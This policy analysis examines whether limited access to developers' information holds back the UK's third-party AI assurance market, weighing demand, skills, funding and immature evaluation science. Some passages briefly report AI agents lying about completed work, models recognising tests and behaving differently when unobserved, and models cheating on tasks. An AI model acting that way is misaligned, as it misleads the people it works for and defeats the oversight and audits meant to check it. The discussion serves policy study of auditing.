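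JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for these standards. According to NPL's event programme, Adam Leon Smith, one of the two independent experts in the UK's consortium, has led projects there, including the standard for quality management systems. The Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, to have a quality management system. ISO and IEC did not write ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act, so a company can't assume that a certificate for it brings the same legal benefit.

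The European standards may matter more to British assessors than any British scheme, because a client that sells a hiring tool in the EU will want an assessment that satisfies the Act. The standards will be less useful for frontier models, for which the EU relies on its voluntary code of practice. The code describes what access outside evaluators should get but doesn't set a pass mark for the tests.

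### How each shortage prolongs the other

A hypothetical London assurance firm has eight employees, and several of its clients use AI agents to write software. The firm wants to offer a check on whether the agents lie about the work they have done. To design the check, it asks the agents' developer for a few thousand transcripts in which the developer already knows which statements were false.

The developer asks which standard requires this. No such standard exists, so the firm can only say it thinks it needs the transcripts, and the developer can't tell whether 50 would be enough. The developer also asks whether anyone has confirmed that the firm can keep transcripts safe, but the firm has no accreditation for this kind of work. The developer declines. Without the transcripts, the firm can't work out whether its method detects lies or only long-winded answers. It therefore has no tested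 method to offer when a standards committee later looks for one, and the next firm that asks for transcripts faces the same two questions.

Financial auditors avoid this circular problem because standards settle in advance much of what they can ask for. A company expects its auditor to ask its bank to confirm its balances, and would look odd if it refused. The auditor has no reason to ask for the sales staff's personal emails. Written requirements protect both sides because they make refusals visible and limit what the client has to hand over. Without such requirements, an AI firm that wants to cooperate may now send too much, and one that doesn't can claim that the request was unreasonable.

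Accreditation could similarly ease developers' fear of leaks. A large developer can investigate one assessor's security but not fifty. It could instead rely on an accreditation body to check each firm's confidentiality rules, conflicts of interest and computer security. Certifiers already accept duties like these for management audits under the clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 on confidentiality and access to documents. Nobody has written an equivalent for firms that test frontier models, although it could draw on the security safeguards proposed by Hurel and colleagues.

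There are some ways around this circular problem. OpenAI gave METR and Apollo access without accreditation because they had built reputations over several years, often through unpaid work. Researchers have developed many auditing methods on open-weight models. ISO and IEC were able to write a management standard without seeing any model's weights, because good management of AI resembles good management of other risks. Laws can also supply one of the missing parts of quality infrastructure, as California may do with its new registry of AI auditors.

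Reputation is a poor substitute for accreditation because it favours established assessors. Assessors with access to models gain the experience on which standards are based. AEF-1, for example, came from an industry group of assessors. Standards from such a group are likely to be practical, but they may also reflect how its members already work and set terms that new firms can't meet. If developers choose which assessors gain experience, and those assessors then write the standards, developers will have indirectly influenced the standards for their own audits. Publishing methods in detail and letting firms without access join standards committees would weaken that influence with little risk to confidential information.

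### An auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a new body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that the US Congress created in 2002 after large accounting scandals. The PCAOB inspects firms that audit listed companies and can punish them. A government agency approves its standards. The AI body would set standards, with final approval from government, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper also recommends graded accreditation, with endorsements for particular specialities, and public analysis of audit quality.

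Such an overseer could inspect a firm's audit file afterwards and withdraw its accreditation if it had signed on weak evidence. UKAS's checks on management certifiers don't do this for frontier models, and a register of individuals would do it only in part. In the earlier example of two firms competing for a developer's audit, the firm that signed on the strength of a few policy documents could lose its accreditation, and the firm that insisted on reading transcripts would then stop losing work for being careful. The overseer would also help with access, because an auditor could tell a developer that the auditor's licence depended on seeing the records.

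The objection is that a body with the power to set standards will want to set them while the methods are still too immature. The experiments described earlier support this, since lie detectors often failed on unfamiliar kinds of lie and tools for reading activations did worse than chat on the hardest models. Requiring either method in 2025 would have misdirected auditors, and firms would have kept using that method because the rules rewarded it. The government had the same fear when it set aside process certification, since a certificate is static and makes a firm slower to adopt a better method.

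An AI model may behave differently in a test if its training included the questions or if it recognises the test, whereas a helmet does not behave differently because its manufacturer has read the test procedure. A published test method therefore loses value faster in AI than in most fields.

The proposal's defenders have a partial answer, since *Frontier AI Auditing* lists "checkbox" audits and standards that lag behind the industry among the main dangers. It recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has selected, and that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Standards could also lapse, so that a required test method expired after a year unless the overseer renewed it.

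The objection is also much stronger against some standards than others. Rules about independence, record-keeping, the number of trials in a test and the model version the auditor received do not depend on any theory of how to catch a deceptive model. They would have been as useful in 2024 as now, and the last two would have made the developers' reports of zero failures comparable. An overseer could begin with these rules and let auditors choose their tests, provided they explained the choice. It would still have grounds to punish the firm that read only policies, because that firm would have to record how little it had seen.

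The slowness of accreditation is a more serious concern. UKAS took 23 months after a standard was published to accredit its first certifier, in a field where general rules for certifiers had existed for years. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide test frontier models, so an overseer that demanded full accreditation from the start could leave developers with almost nobody to hire. Graded accreditation might help if the lowest grade were easy to get and clearly labelled. An overseer would also need inspectors who understand frontier models, and would have to recruit them from the same small group that auditors and developers hire from.

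The overseer would also have trouble getting access. To judge an audit, it would have to see what the auditor saw, including material the developer showed only under strict confidentiality. The Illinois law lets a developer forbid copying and note-taking, so the file of an audit done on its terms would often contain the conclusions but lack much of the evidence.

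## Is information what really holds the supply back?

The tightest limit on an assurance firm determines how much work it does. Suppose a small firm has enough staff for ten audits a year but only four clients, three of whom will share the records it needs. It completes three audits. If the fourth client shared its records, the firm would complete four, and better access could not raise that number until the firm found more clients. Finding six more clients would add more audits than gaining the fourth client's records, even if some of the new clients also withheld theirs.

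DSIT was right that assessors often lack information. It also claimed that this restricts the supply of third-party assurance, which is true only to the extent that there would be more assurance if developers shared more information and nothing else changed.

### What the claim rests on

DSIT suggested that developers' knowledge of their own models "may help to explain" why they are the largest group of suppliers, with 225 of the 524 firms. They rank first partly because DSIT counted the 84 specialists and the 182 diversified firms as separate groups. Together, those two groups have 266 firms, just over half of all suppliers.

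The government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* counted more than 5,800 AI companies in the UK. The two studies may define an AI company differently, but on these figures fewer than 4% of AI companies sell assurance. If knowing how models are made were a decisive advantage, more of them would probably do so. Developers also have other advantages that would produce the same pattern. They already employ machine learning staff, their customers ask for proof that the product works, and they can reuse tools they built to test their own systems.

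Some organisations do their own checks for reasons unrelated to secrecy. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with government and industry. It reports that security organisations built their own assurance because they adopted AI early, had the skills, and found hardly any outside market at the time. Some organisations still prefer to work in-house because vetting a new company takes too long. A developer might do its own checks for the same reasons.

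The growth in specialists also fits poorly with a tight limit on information. DSIT reports that their number rose from 17 to 84 in about two years, although they gained no new right of access. They make up 16% of suppliers but produce about 36% of the market's value. However, this growth doesn't show that their work is good, and DSIT warned of a lack of "quality" third-party supply. Missing information could make each audit shallower without reducing the number of audits.

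The economic analysis behind DSIT's report doesn't settle the question. Frontier Economics estimated the market's size, compared it with other countries' markets, projected its growth from the previous five years' rate, and identified barriers. DSIT reports the headline result as a gap of £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion between the market's turnover and what buyers might spend. The upper figure is nearly five times the lower one, and neither measures how many orders suppliers turned down.

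The consultancy's list of barriers includes information asymmetry. Economists also use that term when a buyer can't tell a good audit from a bad one, so its inclusion isn't evidence that developers' secrecy holds assessors back. The consultancy proposed five areas for policy: awareness of AI risks and of the benefits of assurance, incentives to use assurance, accreditation, support for research and development, and consortiums. A consortium might help assessors learn from developers, but none of the five would directly give assessors access to developers' files.

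The most direct evidence comes from assurance providers, who told the DRCF and the government that they had difficulty getting access. They know their own work, so the difficulty is surely real. But a supplier is more likely to blame an obstacle others created than to say that few customers want its service.

### Too few clients

No general UK law requires companies to buy an AI audit, so most demand is voluntary. DSIT found that most users of assurance want to protect their reputation and may not appreciate its other benefits. Many don't know what services are available. Of the business leaders in its survey, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 62% with bias audits, but only 35% with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

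Karner and colleagues found similar problems in defence and security, where a failure could kill people. Some buyers assume every system they purchase has already been assured, while others can't tell which kind of assurance they need. Much of the funding for autonomous systems in UK defence will not arrive until 2027, and suppliers hesitate to develop a service if they don't know whether it will continue after its pilot.

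In ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance*, one contributor estimates that more assurers are working out what to do about AI tools than are doing it. He adds that companies without AI assurance can still get insurance, though techUK reports that insurers may consider evidence of it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute is more hopeful about voluntary demand in *Going pro?* (2025), citing earlier research that found market forces may be a strong incentive. Companies may want to avoid the embarrassment of a failed system, win customers' trust or reassure investors, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. The DRCF attributes the growth in providers to demand from companies that use AI. If so, supply has already responded to demand without any change in access.

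Weak demand and poor access can also reinforce each other. A bank may decline to buy an audit because it knows the auditor won't get any information about the model behind its product. An economist would record this as a lack of demand, although the bank might have bought the audit if better information had been available.

Karner and colleagues list six limits on the supply of assurance and eight on demand, and information appears in both lists. On the supply side, they say that assurance firms rarely see the training data and real uses of AI in defence and security. The organisations that use the AI often hold this information, so the developers of commercial models couldn't supply it. The interviews suggest that many assurance firms concentrate on frontier AI when clients need checks on a wider range of systems. Karner and colleagues don't rank the limits, and secrecy is unusually strict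 in this sector, so the lists are better evidence of the variety of obstacles than of how much each one matters.

### Money and who provides it

Until recently, even the best-known frontier assessors had modest budgets. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

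Donors may pay a commitment over several years, so commitments differ from yearly contributions. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors in October, more than all the contributions METR reported for 2024. Even so, METR's new $71 million is large next to the cost of an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* put a basic audit at no more than $600,000, so a quarter of the $71 million would pay for nearly 30. METR also has research to fund, and deeper audits cost more.

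For METR, at least, money no longer seems to be the tightest limit. Its funding shortage eased in August, but in November OpenAI still gave it a narrower scope than it had proposed. METR's access at OpenAI and Anthropic did widen that autumn, but the attack on Hugging Face and the public pressure that followed probably explain this better than METR's finances do.

CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Measuring this requires little more than sending a model questions, so such a firm can grow without access to a developer's confidential information. But it can't check how the developer trained the model this way.

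These two organisations are unusual. Many small firms are still waiting for money from the UK's £11 million innovation fund. An earlier scheme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, suggests that even modest grants can produce new methods. The UK government spent just over £500,000 on four teams that developed ways to audit AI for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. The roadmap doesn't report whether any of these methods became a commercial service.

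Who pays for an assessment affects how far people can trust it. If the developer pays, the assessor may fear losing the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the concern goes beyond the fee to what happens after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing that found such incentives push findings in management's favour. They also cite Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

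METR avoids this by relying on donations, and it does not accept gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. According to NPR, METR has disclosed ties to AI companies beyond the model access they give it, including a shared research centre that hosts some company staff, and close personal relationships between some people on one of its projects and staff at AI companies. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

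Organisations can also become dependent on donors, especially when they have only a few. Epoch AI, the non-profit that compiles the index of model capabilities, runs mainly on donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from a single grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. An organisation funded this way doesn't have to please a developer, but it could shrink quickly if one donor changed its priorities. Donors interested in catastrophic risk may also have little reason to pay for audits of hiring software.

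Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, but it wrote in a blog post quoted by CNBC that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Until such a source exists, assessors must either find donors or accept developers' money and persuade the public that their findings are their own. As a result, only some assessors are both funded and independent.

### People who can do the work

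For the roadmap, the UK government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to study what AI auditors need to know. They found that every auditor needs to understand risks and how to reduce them, regulation, ethics and the relevant sector. Auditors who examine governance also need skills such as leadership and strategy, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Both kinds of auditor have to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance.

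Few people enter AI auditing with the combination of skills it needs. Firms train auditors themselves because the available courses are expensive and have little practical use. The UK's occupational standards, which describe the skills that jobs require, include the relevant skills but don't mention AI audit or explain how to combine them, so newcomers have no clear route into the field.

This research describes the shortage but doesn't measure how many posts stay empty or how many clients firms turn away. If skills were the tightest limit, trained auditors would have more work than they could handle, but ICAEW's contributor describes something closer to the opposite. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits strong interest from candidates and generous donors for METR's success in hiring excellent researchers.

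But if developers shared more information, staff could quickly become the tightest limit at the frontier. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years. Twenty assessments of that size a year would need 40 people working full time, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff for everything it does. Many qualified people would also come from AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie note that these recruits may hold shares in a former employer that they can't yet sell.

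Skills also depend on access, since few people can learn to examine a frontier model while developers admit only a handful of assessors. Wider access would probably ease the skills shortage, but only after a year or more.

### Tests that predict too little

Some limits would remain even if developers shared everything. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Results have more sources of variation for a product than for a single model, and more still for several AI agents working together.

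The companies have the same problem. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe no one is watching. He presumably sees more than any visiting assessor, so an outsider with the same access would face the same difficulty.

The science is weak but has some value. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Mallen himself sees fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a goal that extends far beyond it.

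Whether access or the state of the science is the main obstacle depends on what the assessor has to check. An auditor can use established methods to tell from release records whether a company followed its own procedure, so there the main obstacle is access. But no method yet exists for deciding whether a model will behave honestly in untested situations. More access might help researchers invent one, since they need realistic models to study, but it wouldn't let an assurance firm sell a reliable answer now.

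Weak methods also limit the quality of assurance more than its quantity. Firms sell tools with doubtful measurements, and careful firms are the most likely to hold back because they know how little they could honestly conclude.

### Frontier models and everyday AI

The answer differs between the two markets that DSIT's argument combines. In the frontier market, the main clients are a few developers, and the assessors are a small group, mostly non-profits. The developer decides both whether to have an assessment and what to show the assessor, so it is hard to separate demand from access. When a developer declines a thorough examination, the refusal can equally be described as withholding information or as a lack of demand.

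Access is probably the tightest limit on supply, if access includes enough time and the right to report. The evidence comes from particular cases. SecureBio had the staff and methods to test Astra but cut its plans because it had only a few days. METR asked for more than OpenAI agreed to. Anthropic, OpenAI and others have shown interest in outside assessment, and donors have supplied money, so a lack of interest or money doesn't seem to be what stopped these assessments from going further. We can be fairly confident that access is the main limit for the few assessors that developers already invite. There is less evidence about firms that were never invited, which may also lack the skills or the money.

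General assurance for deployers is a different business, with hundreds of suppliers and many thousands of possible clients. Weak demand is the most likely limit there. It explains the survey results, why a contributor to ICAEW's article sees more preparation than work, and why Frontier Economics advises raising awareness and creating incentives. The lack of a trusted mark adds to the problem. Singapore's pilot also suggests that demand is the limit, because its clients were willing and the testers didn't list access to the underlying model among their difficulties.

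This conclusion is less certain than the one about the frontier. It rests on surveys, a few dozen interviews and one pilot with volunteers, and nobody has counted how often each obstacle prevents an audit. Lack of information clearly limits some services for deployers, such as explaining why a commercial model's behaviour changed after an update.

DSIT's argument about access therefore fits non-profits such as METR and SecureBio much better than it fits a firm that reviews a hospital's policies. But its figures leave out such non-profits, because the 524 suppliers it counts are commercial firms, mostly outside the frontier market.

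### Observations that would separate the explanations

Different limits would leave different traces in the market.

| What to observe | If information is the tightest limit | If another limit is tighter |
|---|---|---|
| Services for open-weight and closed models | Outside firms sell deeper tests for open-weight models | Services are equally thin for both |
| New audit firms in Illinois | Few enter until auditors can see developers' records in 2028 | Firms enter earlier because they expect clients |
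| Enquiries that never become audits | Most fail because the client can't or won't provide records | Most fail over price, staff or loss of interest |
| Fees and waiting times | Auditors stand idle while clients wait for a developer's permission | Long queues and rising fees point to skills; idle auditors without enquiries point to demand |

Comparing open-weight and closed models could already help show whether limited access to information holds back the supply of audits. Much research on auditing methods uses open-weight models, which suggests that access to weights matters for research, but nobody seems to have studied whether firms sell more extensive services for those models. Even a clear result would concern only access to weights, not to training data or internal test results. The models also differ in size and in who uses them, so a fair comparison would need open and closed models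 with similar abilities and customers.

Illinois's law gives auditors clients and a right to records at the same time, so a rise in the number of auditors after 2028 wouldn't show which of the two caused it. But if new firms hire staff and develop methods in 2027, before any auditor can demand a document, they must be responding to expected clients. METR and Vals AI grew in 2026, also before any such right existed. New York City's audit rule, which gave auditors no right to data, is only a partial contrast because employers could decide that it didn't cover them.

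A survey of failed enquiries would be quicker than waiting for evidence from Illinois. The UK's consortium is already asking assurance providers what information they need, and it could also ask each of them why its last 20 failed enquiries didn't lead to work. If 12 in every 20 had failed because a client or its supplier wouldn't share records, that would be the first direct measurement supporting DSIT's claim. If only two in every 20 had failed for that reason, the government would do better to focus on finding clients.
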